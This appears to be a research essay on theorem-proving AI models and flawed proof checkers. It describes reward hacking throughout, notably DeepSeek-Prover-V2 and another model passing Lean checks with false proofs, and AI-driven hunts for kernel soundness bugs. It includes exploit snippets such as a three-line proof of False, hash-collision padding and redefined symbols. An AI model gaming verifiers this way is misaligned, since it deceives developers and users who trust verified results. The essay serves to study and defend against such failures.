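Some triggers are improbable even for a model that understands them, but an agent with a computer can search for the improbable part. To compare expressions quickly, the kernel gives each one a short number called a hash, and two different expressions rarely share one. The published exploit for the phantom-parameter bug padded two expressions until their hashes matched, according to VulnCheck's *lean 4 kernel type checking bypass via mismatched structure projections*. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, part of a public collection of difficult inputs for Lean checkers, contains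 another false proof that depends on matching hashes. The affected kernels rejected an essential part of that proof once the hashes no longer matched.

If a hash has 32 bits, the chance that two given expressions have the same hash is about one in four billion. No model would write such a pair from memory, but a simple loop can keep changing the padding until it finds one. For an agent that can run code, finding the pair takes some computing time and should not count as another factor of q.

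These successes show that models can find checker bugs by reasoning. They give little evidence of how often a model in training would do so unprompted, and no evidence of how often it would hit a bug by accident. A published exploit can also make later discoveries easier if it ends up in the training data of a model whose developers have not installed the patch.

Developers can sometimes have the checker reject the rare inputs that might trigger a bug. Since version 4.33.1, Lean's kernel has by default rejected natural numbers that take up more than 128 MB, which keeps its arithmetic within a well-tested range. Hardly any legitimate proof needs a number that large, so the limit gets in the way of almost no one. Rocq's developers couldn't reject functions that call one another, because too many honest users need them, so they had to repair the check itself. Thomas, who took the optimistic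 side of the bet against Max, makes the related point that an exploit in a metaprogram usually has to call distinctive functions, which a reviewer can often find with a text search.

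## What happened when provers were trained or sampled at scale against flawed checking?

The best-documented case of a prover exploiting flawed checking involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a pair of language models that write Lean proofs. The Chinese company DeepSeek released them in April 2025, one with 671 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. The smaller model learned to write files that passed DeepSeek's pipeline but contained no proof, although neither model was asked to look for flaws in the checking.

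### A skill that reinforcement learning seemed to discover

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways DeepSeek used Lean's verdict in training. The first was expert iteration, in which the current model attempts problems that earlier versions failed to solve, and the accepted proofs are added to the examples that the next version imitates. The second, which came afterward, was reinforcement learning with GRPO. At each step the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 attempts in all, and an attempt earned 1 if the pipeline accepted it and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose hard problems that the model could already solve some of the time. They trained a smaller model on output from the large model's reinforcement learning and on proofs from expert iteration, and then trained it with reinforcement learning too.

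Each model could reason in words before writing Lean code or write the code straight away. The models solved the following numbers of problems out of 658 on PutnamBench.

| Model and mode | 32 attempts | 128 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with reasoning | 22 | 33 | 49 |
| Large, code only | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| Small, with reasoning | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Small, code only | 11 | 15 | 23 |

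The bottom row is odd because the small model beat one almost a hundred times its size when both wrote only code. The small model also did twice as well without reasoning as with it. It solved thirteen problems that the large model had not, which raised DeepSeek's combined total from 49 to 62.

Ren and colleagues reported this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". They had noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, which come from the part of Lean's library on the sizes of finite and infinite sets. They thought this technique helped the model with counting problems, and they printed two of the proofs as examples.

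Jiang (2025) announced the record on Lean's forum in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, and readers objected within a day. One user, Wang Jingting, replied that both printed proofs relied on the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. Rute agreed that the proofs looked wrong, since they ignored most of the assumptions.

### How the theorem disappeared

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the problem to a few lines. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, then shortened the example further:

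```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used, processed this file without an error or a warning.

`apply?` searches the library for lemmas that fit the goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the proof, it fills the gap with `sorryAx` so that the author can keep working. It also marks this placeholder as "synthetic", which is supposed to mean that Lean has already reported an error there, but `apply?` had not reported one.

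The line above it mentions a type without giving its level. Lean sorts types into levels, as Rocq does, and a proof may not introduce a level that the theorem's statement lacks. Lean detected the violation and stopped processing the theorem before the step that sends it to the kernel and warns about `sorry`. Lean also hid the error message because it contained the synthetic placeholder. Such messages are hidden on the assumption that they only repeat an earlier error.

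As a result, Lean did not add theorem `f` to the environment, its record of everything defined and proved so far, and the kernel never received a proof to check. Citing `f` in a later line produced an unknown-name error. Morrison therefore called this a user interface bug rather than a soundness bug. That is correct, but a model whose reward depends on Lean's messages gains just as much from a missing error message as from a faulty kernel.

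In DeepSeek's proofs, `Cardinal.toNat` had the same role as `Type _`. Rute gave an example, using only normal parts of Lean, that "proves" any two natural numbers equal. It converts both numbers to sizes of sets, calls `apply?` to equate the sizes, and converts them back to numbers.

The exploit needs only two unusual choices, a call to `apply?` where it cannot succeed and a term with an unspecified level. Nobody has published the probabilities, but a model could easily make both choices by accident. However, Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that he had not seen `apply?` in any of that prover's proofs, although DeepSeek tested both provers in the same environment.

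The bug affected Lean up to version 4.12.0. In version 4.13.0 the developers moved the check on levels to a later stage, which removed the bug, apparently by accident. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the current version, and the developers fixed it two days later, in a release candidate for 4.20.0. Zhu knew of no earlier report, and Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, could not say whether anyone had noticed the bug before. The small model had probably found a bug that Lean's developers did not know about, in a version then about nine months old.

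### Which checks would have caught it?

Forum users tried the usual ways of checking a Lean file, some on the false proofs and some on short examples of the bug. In Lean 4.9.0 they got these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors and warnings in the editor | None |
| Build that treats warnings as failures | Success |
| lean4checker, which rechecks a compiled file with the kernel | Success |
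| Axiom report | Unknown theorem |
| Rob Lewis's autograder | Theorem missing from the submission |
| SafeVerify | Theorem missing from the submission |

The third row is the most surprising, because lean4checker does use the kernel. However, it rechecks only the theorems it finds in the file. The false theorem was not there, and a kernel recheck that does not require a particular theorem to be present will pass even an empty file.

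Lewis had written the autograder to mark students' homework. Like SafeVerify, it compares a submission with a reference file, so it noticed that the "student" had not handed in the theorem. Xin said that the previous prover's checking script relied on warning messages and expected that the new one did too. Even a script that rejected every file with a warning would have accepted one of the two printed proofs, which produced none. (It would have rejected a false miniF2F proof, because Lean warned that some of its tactics never ran.)

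The axiom report exposed the problem only because it could not find the theorem. While investigating, Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19.0 that made the report show no problem for a theorem containing `sorry`, although the build still showed an error. A pipeline that relied on the build alone would therefore have failed in 4.9.0, and one that relied on the axiom report alone could have failed in 4.19.0.

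A pipeline that accepted a file only if the kernel had checked a proof of the requested theorem would have rejected DeepSeek's false proofs. Morrison thought anyone who builds an AI pipeline or an autograder should be responsible for confirming that the theorem exists. Rute replied that Lean needed to provide a robust, easy-to-use tool, because otherwise people would be lazy. Both seem right, and Lean's developers have since released a tool called comparator.

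### How many of DeepSeek's results were wrong?

Forum users confirmed three false proofs. Two were the printed PutnamBench examples, for problems from 2005 and 2007. The third was among DeepSeek's 439 published miniF2F solutions. The theorem it claimed to prove follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Since the theorem is true, nobody could have spotted the mistake from the statement alone. Volunteers reran the other published solutions and found nothing wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* also reports at least three false proofs.

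The large model's PutnamBench result held up well. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, ran SafeVerify on the model's 49 proofs, and all of them passed, so no problems were lost to the `apply?` bug. The total still fell to 47 because two problems had been misformalized as much easier statements, and the model did not solve the corrected versions. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) uses the corrected figure in its comparison of provers.

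DeepSeek revised its paper in the summer of 2025. According to a post in Jiang's thread, the new version acknowledges that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. This does not establish whether all 13 of the small model's extra solutions were false. Without them, the model would have solved 10 problems by writing only code, close to the 11 it solved with reasoning. This suggests that most of the 13 were false, though the model may not have been equally good in both modes.

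### Did the model learn the trick from rewards or from examples?

DeepSeek credited reinforcement learning in its heading, but the pipeline probably accepted the false miniF2F proof before the main reinforcement learning began. Ren and colleagues say that they collected nearly all their solutions to the half of miniF2F that includes this problem during an earlier stage, in which a 7-billion-parameter prover filled in the steps of longer proofs. The large model later added only two solutions, both to problems from a different competition.

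One forum user instead suspected that the large model had written the false proof, because the revised paper lists one fewer problem in that model's table. But the table also includes solutions from the earlier stage, so the missing problem does not establish which model wrote the proof.

Any false proofs that expert iteration accepted became examples for later models to imitate. Khalifa and colleagues found that a small share of cheating examples can be enough to start a model cheating. The small model may have learned the trick this way, and reinforcement learning may only have made it more common. The cause was selection by a faulty verdict, whether the trick began in expert iteration or in reinforcement learning. But if it began in expert iteration, a developer who inspected only the reinforcement learning would have missed its origin.

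Rute was surprised that the model did not use `apply?` more often, since it could "solve" anything with it. Leni Aniva, another contributor, guessed that DeepSeek had not trained the model for long enough. The choice of training problems may also have limited its use. DeepSeek picked problems that the model could sometimes solve legitimately, and an exploit spreads more slowly when it competes with valid proofs.

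The habit persisted after the bug that had rewarded it was gone. When Vamshi and Yang tested the small model in 2026, they used Lean 4.15.0, and the false proofs they found on PutnamBench failed in a different way. Their axiom reports listed `sorryAx`, so these theorems did exist, and the kernel had accepted them because they relied on that axiom. Morrison had shown that Lean 4.15.0 prints the usual warning for the three-line example. The model may have used a variant that avoids the warning, or the pipeline may have missed it. Vamshi and Yang describe scanning the source text, where a search for `sorry` would not match `apply?`.

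The other two provers in their test, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, produced no such proofs. We would expect this if DeepSeek's model had learned the trick in training, but the three models also differ in many other ways. On a set of 200 physics problems, DeepSeek's model tried something like the exploit on only one, and the file did not compile. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model was too weak in the subject to write the surrounding Lean code.

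*Prover Agent* (2025) mentions a bug separate from DeepSeek's. It was in the REPL, a program that passes commands to Lean and collects the replies, and it could also let invalid proofs through. *Prover Agent* reran Goedel-Prover-V2 to get a reliable baseline.

### A score of 99.83%

A more complete takeover occurred in a smaller project. Gittis (2025), in *Potential tactic bug*, reported that after many rounds of gradual progress, a model in training had suddenly reached 99.83% on miniF2F. All of its proofs used the same bug. (No whole number of miniF2F's 488 problems gives exactly that percentage, so it may be an average over several attempts.)

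The example that Gittis posted is a competition problem about complex numbers whose answer is 36, but the proof has nothing to do with complex numbers. It begins by replacing the goal with False, which Lean permits because a proof of False would prove everything. To get False, it tries to show that 2 < 2. It does this by looking for a number b such that

2 < b and b ≤ 2.

No number b satisfies both 2 < b and b ≤ 2. The tactic `bound` proved the first inequality with b = 3, since 2 < 3, but did not record that choice. The tactic `positivity` then proved the second with b = 0, since 0 ≤ 2, and Lean's front end treated the proof as complete.

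The kernel rejected the proof because the two halves did not fit together. But Lean displayed that error next to the theorem's name, while the panel at the end of the script showed "No Goals". Gittis had always checked proofs by looking at the end of the script, and said that the "No Goals" message had allowed the model to cheat.

A tactic had a bug that nobody in the discussion seems to have known about, and the scoring treated the tactic's result as final. Checking the proof with the kernel would have stopped the exploit on the first attempt, even without any check on the statement.

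Because the proof discards the goal in its first step, the same few lines work on nearly any theorem. That probably explains why exploits of one bug could spread across an entire benchmark. DeepSeek's exploit was almost as general but stayed confined to a minority of problems, and the reason is less clear. Gittis did not describe the training problems or report the number of attempts, so we can't tell whether the exploit spread as fast as the simple equations for training would predict.

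### When the model can edit the question

DeepSeek's and Gittis's models did not change the theorem statement. LongCat-Flash-Prover, a 560-billion-parameter model released by the Chinese company Meituan in March 2026, had more freedom because it submitted whole Lean files, including the statement it was supposed to prove and everything before it. In one mode, it also wrote its own helper lemmas ahead of the main theorem.

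Meituan's Lean server classified each file as failing, containing `sorry`, or passing. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* points out that a file could pass and still not match the original problem, because the model had changed the theorem or the context in which Lean compiled it. The model could also invent an axiom. The kernel works correctly in all these cases.

Meituan therefore added a second check, called legality detection. A small parser turns the original statement and the submitted file into syntax trees and compares them, and a file must pass both this comparison and the server. With both checks, the model solved 28.9% of PutnamBench within 32 attempts and 41.5% within 220. These were the best results of any prover with public weights at the time, so the stricter checking did not stop the model from learning to prove hard theorems.

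Lean users had known about this kind of cheating for at least ten months. In May 2025, contributors to Jiang's thread suggested that a model could switch off a safety setting, redefine the symbols in a theorem, or run operating system commands to take over the checking program. One of them, David Xu, wrote a file that redefines Lean's square root to return its input unchanged and then proves that 2 = √2. The kernel accepts the proof because the statement now means 2 = 2.

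Xu's theorem looks exactly as it would without the redefined symbol, so comparing only the theorem's text would not catch the trick. SafeVerify did catch it, because it compares statements after elaboration, when the symbol has already been replaced by its new meaning. Meituan's check may catch it too, since it also looks for changes to the surrounding context, but it uses its own parser, which in effect becomes part of its trusted computing base. Any Lean file can change the language's syntax, and if Meituan's parser and Lean's parse a file differently, a model could exploit the difference.

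Checking the proof with the kernel and comparing the elaborated statements would have stopped a model from changing the theorem, but not from inventing an axiom, because the statement would be intact and the kernel would accept the axiom without proof. The pipeline also needs a list of permitted axioms, which SafeVerify and comparator both have.

### An audit that can overrule the verifier

Invented assumptions are an even bigger problem for verifiers without a small kernel. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs that satisfy a given specification, along with the hints a verifier needs to prove that they do. They used Dafny and Nagini, a similar tool for Python. A model can cheat either tool by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it was meant to prove. Both tools normally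 allow these changes, so the verifier is working as designed when it accepts the result.

Ma and colleagues added an audit that outranks the verifier. It recovers the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, and it looks for assumptions that the author of the task did not write. The score for a submission is

s = Ω − A − 3C + 2H.

Here Ω is the weighted share of the required proof steps that the program completes, from 0 to 1. A, C and H are each either 0 or 1. A is 1 if the model changed the specification, C is 1 if it assumed something it should have proved, and H is 1 if the program verifies and passes the audit. This gives the following ranking.

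| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete and honest | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete but honest | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption | −2 or lower |

Under a reward of 1 or 0, a cheat that gets caught scores the same as an honest failure, so a model that can't solve a problem loses nothing by trying to cheat. Under this score, by contrast, it does better to hand in an unfinished proof than to cheat.

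Ma and colleagues gave partial credit for proof steps but fixed the list of required steps before each attempt. Otherwise, a model could have earned points by adding and proving trivial conditions, such as the claim that "true" holds on every pass through a loop.

On a benchmark of Dafny programs, the share of unseen tasks for which a 35-billion-parameter model wrote a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. A reward of 1 or 0 raised it only to 71.0%. When the model only had to add the missing hints to a program that was already correct, the two rewards did almost equally well, with 76.7% and 75.2%. All of these figures count only submissions that passed the audit.

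The difference between 71.0% and 93.5% mainly measures the benefit of partial credit, not the effect of the audit, because both rewards required an honest proof. Measuring how much cheating the audit prevented would require training the same model without it, and Ma and colleagues report no such run.

The model could run the audit on a draft before submitting, so training might eventually teach the model what the audit misses. The audit also doesn't guard against errors inside the verifier, so a program that triggered a bug in the solver without changing the specification would earn the full score.

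### The kernel was never the weak point

None of these models is known to have exploited a kernel bug. DeepSeek's false proofs never reached the kernel in Lean 4.9.0, and the kernel rejected the proofs in Gittis's project. The cheats that Meituan screened for gave the kernel valid proofs of the wrong statement. Dafny and Nagini have no kernel. Rute recalled that an earlier prover, Graph2Tac, had also cheated, but only by using an axiom equivalent to False that its developers forgot to exclude.

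In all of these cases, a smaller trusted computing base would have made a difference, but a smaller kernel would not. A pipeline that judges proofs by Lean's messages is reliable only if the parser, the elaborator, every tactic and the code that prints warnings are all correct. DeepSeek's pipeline therefore relied on nearly all of Lean, although Lean is designed so that users need to trust only a small part of it.

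These cases are evidence that ordinary training can find flaws in the front end that nobody was looking for. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* goes further, concluding that provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". That is too strong, because DeepSeek's previous prover apparently did not exploit the `apply?` bug.

These exploits provide limited evidence about kernels, because most of the checks that exposed them rely on the kernel being correct. A file that exploited a kernel bug could have the correct statement and a clean axiom report, and SafeVerify would accept it. Wang and Rute caught DeepSeek's false proofs by reading them, but nobody reads most of the files that a pipeline accepts during training.

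Rerunning proofs in a newer version of Lean can expose those that relied on a kernel bug the developers have since fixed, but they are easy to overlook among proofs that fail for other reasons. When a forum user moved DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions from Lean 4.9.0 to 4.19.0, 73 stopped working, most because a library theorem had been renamed and others because a tactic behaved differently or Lean ran out of stack space.

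## What did AI systems find when they were asked to break proof checkers?

Nobody has shown that any of the provers in those cases reached a kernel bug. In 2026, however, several people deliberately searched for such bugs and left much of the searching to AI systems.

People had seldom tried to break proof checkers before. In January 2026, after Hanson posted the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that used a malformed number, Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, replied that similar exploits were almost certainly possible. Böving suspected that the only reason nobody had built them was that too few people in the Lean community had the skill and willingness to do so. Another contributor asked why anyone except an AI company should care whether somebody could game a Lean proof. A capable AI system makes skill and willingness less scarce, since anyone can ask it to spend a night on the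 problem.

### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026, Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in Rocq and Lean. The model had tips from experts and about 72 hours of computing. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none that worked against Lean's official kernel.

Seven is a lot for Rocq, whose list of critical bugs grew by fewer than three entries a year over two decades. (The comparison is rough, because two proofs of False can rest on the same bug.)

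Lean's kernel had at least one bug that the search could have found but missed. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), an advisory to a security mailing list, lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected by the phantom-parameter bug, so the bug was already there in March.

It may have missed several more. Lean's developers fixed seven soundness bugs in the kernel that summer. Suppose that all seven already existed in March and that the search had the same independent chance p of finding each one. The chance of finding none is then

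(1 − p)^7,

which is about 5% when p = 0.35. On these assumptions, p was probably below about a third. Both assumptions are shaky, because some of the bugs may have been newer and because a search that overlooks one part of a kernel will miss every bug in it. Still, a failed search by one model is weak evidence that a kernel is sound.

The model also sometimes classified bugs it had found as unexploitable, and experts then exploited them. A developer who used these classifications to prioritize repairs would have given some real soundness bugs low priority. It is safer to fix every departure from the rules of the logic, even if nobody has used it to prove False.

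### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug, issue 14484, that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean lets an author declare a constant as opaque, which hides its value from later proofs. The kernel checked that the values of ordinary definitions contained no free variables, which are placeholders that the definition gives no meaning, but it did not check the values of opaque constants for them.

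Hulin's bug was real but not very dangerous. To exploit it, a submitter had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference points out that such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Anyone who checked proofs with comparator was safe from the bug.

The next bug, issue 14576, was worse. It let Lean's kernel accept a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, made with AI assistance, on July 25. It contained no `sorry` and had a clean axiom report, and a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the bug could also get a false proof past comparator.

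This was the phantom-parameter bug. The disproof got past nanoda because of an unrelated mistake that its maintainers had just fixed. Kiran Gopinathan, who writes the kirancodes blog, reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported the bug on July 28. According to de Moura, the developers had a fix within an hour.

Brossard then built a proof of 0 = 1 that passed Lean's strictest level of checking without any axioms, and rated the bug 7.1 out of 10 on a standard scale of severity. He also noted that the Lean project had no private channel for reporting security flaws. That is common enough in mathematical software, whose developers had little reason to think of their users as attackers. (The advisory was wrong on one point. It warned on August 2 that no stable release contained the fix, but Lean 4.32.2 had come out on July 28.)

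The model apparently did not deceive Kumar. In *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug?*, Max writes that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to help launch a company. The company uses Candle, a verified checker that Kumar co-wrote. Max adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheat. The Collatz case is therefore evidence of what a knowledgeable person with an AI system can get past two checkers, but not evidence that a model will try to do this when its user wants a real theorem.

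People reported Hulin's bug, the mistake in nanoda and the phantom-parameter bug within about a week. Breitner suggested that the timing was simply due to strong enough models becoming available. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that "this is going to keep happening."

### The August bug hunt

The discoveries continued, partly because Lean's developers now had help. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found six more sets of programming mistakes by August 1. The Lean Language Reference lists three of the six as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. The developers also fixed the other two without waiting to see whether someone could use them to prove False. This was sensible, given that Claude had misjudged some of the bugs in March.

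Only one of the three soundness bugs could get past comparator, because the trick behind the other two stopped working once comparator exported the proof.

The search continued through August, and de Moura published a postmortem on August 24. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove False, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Selsam reported all three, using OpenAI's internal models.

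One bug was in the equality cache from the section on rare triggers, whose results depended on the order of the queries. The second involved Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Consider the proposition "there is a number". One proof might use 0 as its example, and another might use 1. If a later step could extract the numbers from these equal proofs, it would follow that 0 = 1. Lean's kernel has a guard that prevents this kind of extraction, but the guard depends on a check for whether something is a proposition. When the kernel could not determine this, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the term, so the guard was not applied.

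The kernel accepted the term in a case of doubt, and the repaired version rejects it. This optimistic kind of error did the most damage in the training experiments of Arunkumar and colleagues.

The third route was the overflowing reference count, from the same earlier section as the cache.

All three routes require deliberately constructed input. According to the release notes, they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, but not for people who only check their own work.

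### Flaws underneath the kernel

AI-assisted searches exposed three flaws in Lean's runtime that year, including the overflowing counter. The people who found the other two were not trying to prove anything false.

In the April experiment described in the first section, kirancodes had a Claude agent test a verified compression program. Before handing it over, kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Overnight, the agent set up 16 fuzzers, which ran for about 19 hours, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modeled on known flaws in similar software.

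The agent, which still did not know about the proofs, described the verified code as among the most memory-safe it had analyzed. It found the overflow in Lean's runtime, which affected every version of Lean up to then, and a problem in an unverified part of the program that reads archives. A 156-byte file could crash that part.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes the flaw made public in September. The security firm found it while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with a new skill for code review. The flaw was in a low-level Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Evaluating the function both ways in a proof could therefore show that an empty string equals a non-empty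 one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction in a few lines.

The kernel worked correctly here. The proof needs `native_decide`, the tactic that relies on compiled code, and the axiom report lists the extra axiom. A pipeline that forbids the tactic would have rejected the proof. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after it was reported, and within five days they had also removed the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code.

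The string flaw could mislead only users who had chosen to trust the compiler. The overflowing counter was more serious because Lean's official kernel uses the same runtime, so even users who avoided `native_decide` depended on that runtime.

### Why a proof checker is a convenient target

Memory errors are easier to search for than logic bugs because they often crash the program or trigger an alarm in a standard tool. Most kernel bugs are logic bugs, in which a program runs normally but breaks the rules it is meant to follow. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

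If a proof checker accepts a proof of False without extra axioms, something in the checker is broken. This nearly perfect test lets an AI agent try one idea after another and know at once when it has succeeded. In most other software, a person has to decide whether a strange result is a bug.

That test is all-or-nothing, as discussed earlier, which makes blind search very slow. But these agents could first read the source code for a place where the kernel departs from the logic, then try to build a proof that exploits it. Finding such a flaw is partial progress that a search scored only on accepted proofs would lack. In March, Claude sometimes found a flaw but wrongly gave up on exploiting it. In August, an OpenAI agent used the report of the cache bug to produce two distinct exploits. Models may have improved at exploiting flaws between March and August, but two different models working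 on different bugs are weak evidence of a trend.

### Are people finding bugs faster than before?

The table lists the flaws in Lean from these searches.

| Mistake | Layer | Searcher and AI system | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array size wraps around | Runtime | kirancodes, Claude | April |
| No check for free variables in opaque constants | Kernel | Hulin, GPT-5.6 Sol | July |
| No type check on phantom parameters | Kernel | Kumar, unnamed AI system | July |
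| Failure to recognize some possible propositions | Kernel | Selsam, OpenAI's security AI | July–August |
| Clash between users' names and the kernel's own | Kernel | Selsam, OpenAI's security AI | July–August |
| Soundness fault in the module system | Kernel, as de Moura counts it | Selsam, OpenAI's security AI | July–August |
| Equality answers depend on the order of questions | Kernel | Selsam, OpenAI's internal models | August |
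| "Not a proposition" as the answer in doubtful cases | Kernel | Selsam, OpenAI's internal models | August |
| Reference count wraps around | Runtime | Selsam, OpenAI's internal models | August |
| Compiled string function disagrees with its definition | Runtime | Trail of Bits, GPT-5.6 | September |

Lean's developers released fixes for the seven kernel bugs in less than eight weeks, between July 22 and September 14. Lean has no long public list of bugs to compare with Rocq's, but this is a higher rate than members of the Equational Theories Project suggested in 2025, when they called Lean's soundness bugs "rare".

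The jump doesn't mean that the kernel got worse. Suppose a kernel contains K bugs and a search finds each of them at a rate h per year. Discoveries then arrive at the rate

h · K · e^(−ht),

where t is the time in years since the search began. With ten bugs and h = 0.02, users find about one every five years at first. If better searchers raise h to 1, they find about six in the first year and fewer than one in the third. A burst of discoveries is what we should expect when a much better method meets an old stock of bugs.

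The formula is too optimistic about the third year. It assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, but some bugs in a real kernel are much harder to find than others. It also assumes that nobody adds new bugs, but Lean's developers are now rewriting parts of the kernel. The Collatz case also drew people to the kernel who might otherwise have worked on something else, so nobody can yet separate the effect of better models from the effect of more people looking for bugs.

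Finding these bugs clearly costs much less than the expert labor it used to take, but the cost per bug is harder to estimate. Stérin's search took about 72 hours of computing, plus the experts' time, and produced seven proofs of False, or roughly one per ten hours of computing. The experiment by kirancodes took a weekend. The release notes don't include the computing time for the bugs that Hulin and Selsam reported, or the number of searches that found nothing. OpenAI's internal models may also have been expensive to run.

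De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls AI agents "very effective" at finding vulnerabilities, including those in Lean's kernel. This is partly good news for the developers, because a bug hunt by AI agents tests the checker against a source that searches for files the checker will accept. As we saw earlier, a clean record with human users is weak evidence of how a checker will fare against such a source. Once the developers repair a bug that the agents find, a prover can no longer exploit it.

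### Nobody had asked for a theorem

Whether a model being trained only to prove theorems could hit the same bugs depends on how often it would attack the kernel and how often those attacks would succeed. The 2026 searches are good evidence only about the success rate, because asking a model for an exploit all but guaranteed that it would try. That rate can be high for a model with the source code, hours of computing and permission to run its own programs.

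The success rate may be lower in training, because a prover usually has a limited number of words for each attempt, works on a theorem rather than the kernel's source code, and would not get the expert tips that Stérin's model had. But a training run includes millions of attempts, and a prover that has long attempts and can run code freely would be in much the same position as the bug hunters' agents.

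The April and September discoveries were the closest to accidental, since neither search was meant to prove a false theorem. But both searches began with a request to look for bugs, and both found them in the runtime rather than a kernel. Max suspects that some of OpenAI's reports began as reward hacking, and if so, they would be the missing evidence about kernels. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 attribute the three August discoveries to "AI adversarial testing", which sounds like a deliberate search, but they don't establish how OpenAI first came across the earlier ones.

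## Is a wrong theorem statement a likelier route to false verification than an unsound checker?

The false proofs in the previous section all depended on a mistake in a checker or in the code underneath it. A misformalization, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal claim, can cause a false acceptance when all of that code is correct. Suppose a bank wants to verify that a payment never takes an account below zero, and an engineer writes this in Lean:

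```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance payment : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - payment := Nat.zero_le _
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtraction on `Nat` must return a natural number, and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The theorem therefore holds for every balance and payment, because no natural number is below zero, and every sound kernel will accept the proof. But a customer with $3 can still spend $5. With integers, 3 − 5 would be −2, so the theorem would be false and no sound kernel would accept a proof of it.

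Lean has similar conventions, such as setting 2/0 to 0. They don't make the logic unsound, but they can change what a statement means without any warning.

Contradictory hypotheses are even worse, because any conclusion follows from them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found a case in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. An early version of the statement assumed that N was the smallest period of a word, but it defined "period" so loosely that it was easy to prove in Lean that a smaller number was also a period. This contradiction made the theorem vacuous, so a prover could prove it without doing any combinatorics.

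### How often are statements wrong?

Statement errors are common even in benchmarks that researchers have used for years. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) compared the formal and informal versions of all 488 problems in miniF2F, found discrepancies in more than half, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Some statements left out part of the problem, and others added a helpful assumption or covered only non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as stated.

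Ospanov and colleagues also measured how many accepted proofs would count at a mathematical olympiad. One AI model translated each problem into Lean and another tried to prove it. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but the figure fell to 49.2% after the researchers excluded proofs of excessively simplified problems, so more than a third of the accepted proofs would have earned no credit. Most of the loss came from the benchmark's own wording. After the researchers corrected it, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%.

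*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and a machine could certify 398 of them as real faults, for instance by giving a counterexample. Several of the versions share the same problems, so we can't conclude that 4% of statements are wrong. The checks also can't detect when a statement has no other fault but doesn't capture what its author meant.

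One of the five benchmarks is ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover. Some of its problems are wrong because of natural-number subtraction, as in the bank example. Another was already wrong in English, because its formula for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy has two variables swapped. The simplest case gives x = 2 and y = 5, which makes the left side 28 and the right side 40.

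Rute complained in 2025 that every new benchmark has such errors and that people then circulate versions with different corrections. One of the proofs in DeepSeek's paper was of a misformalized miniF2F theorem. But Rute guessed that more of miniF2F's bad statements were false than vacuous. A false statement lowers an honest prover's score, but it can't cause a false acceptance unless something else in the pipeline fails. The share of statements that are wrong is therefore higher than the share that will produce false acceptances.

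It can be hard to tell whether a theorem statement is wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* criticizes the Lean version of a textbook exercise on linear maps for omitting the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which it describes as essential. The theorem is true without that condition, because Lean's axiom of choice guarantees that every subspace has a complement, which is what the exercise asks for. The Lean statement is more general than the exercise, so a proof of it also proves the exercise.

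### What does OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalization establish?

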